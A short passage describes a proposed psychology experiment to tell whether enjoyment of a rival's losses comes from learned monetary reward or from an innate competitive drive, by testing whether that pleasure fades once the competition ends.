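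Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by ending the competition. Participants would first compete with someone for money, then watch that person win and lose many times with nothing at stake. If they enjoy the rival's losses because those losses used to earn them money, the pleasure should fade about as fast as it does for other learned rewards. If an innate drive produces the pleasure, it should last as long as they still see the person as a rival.
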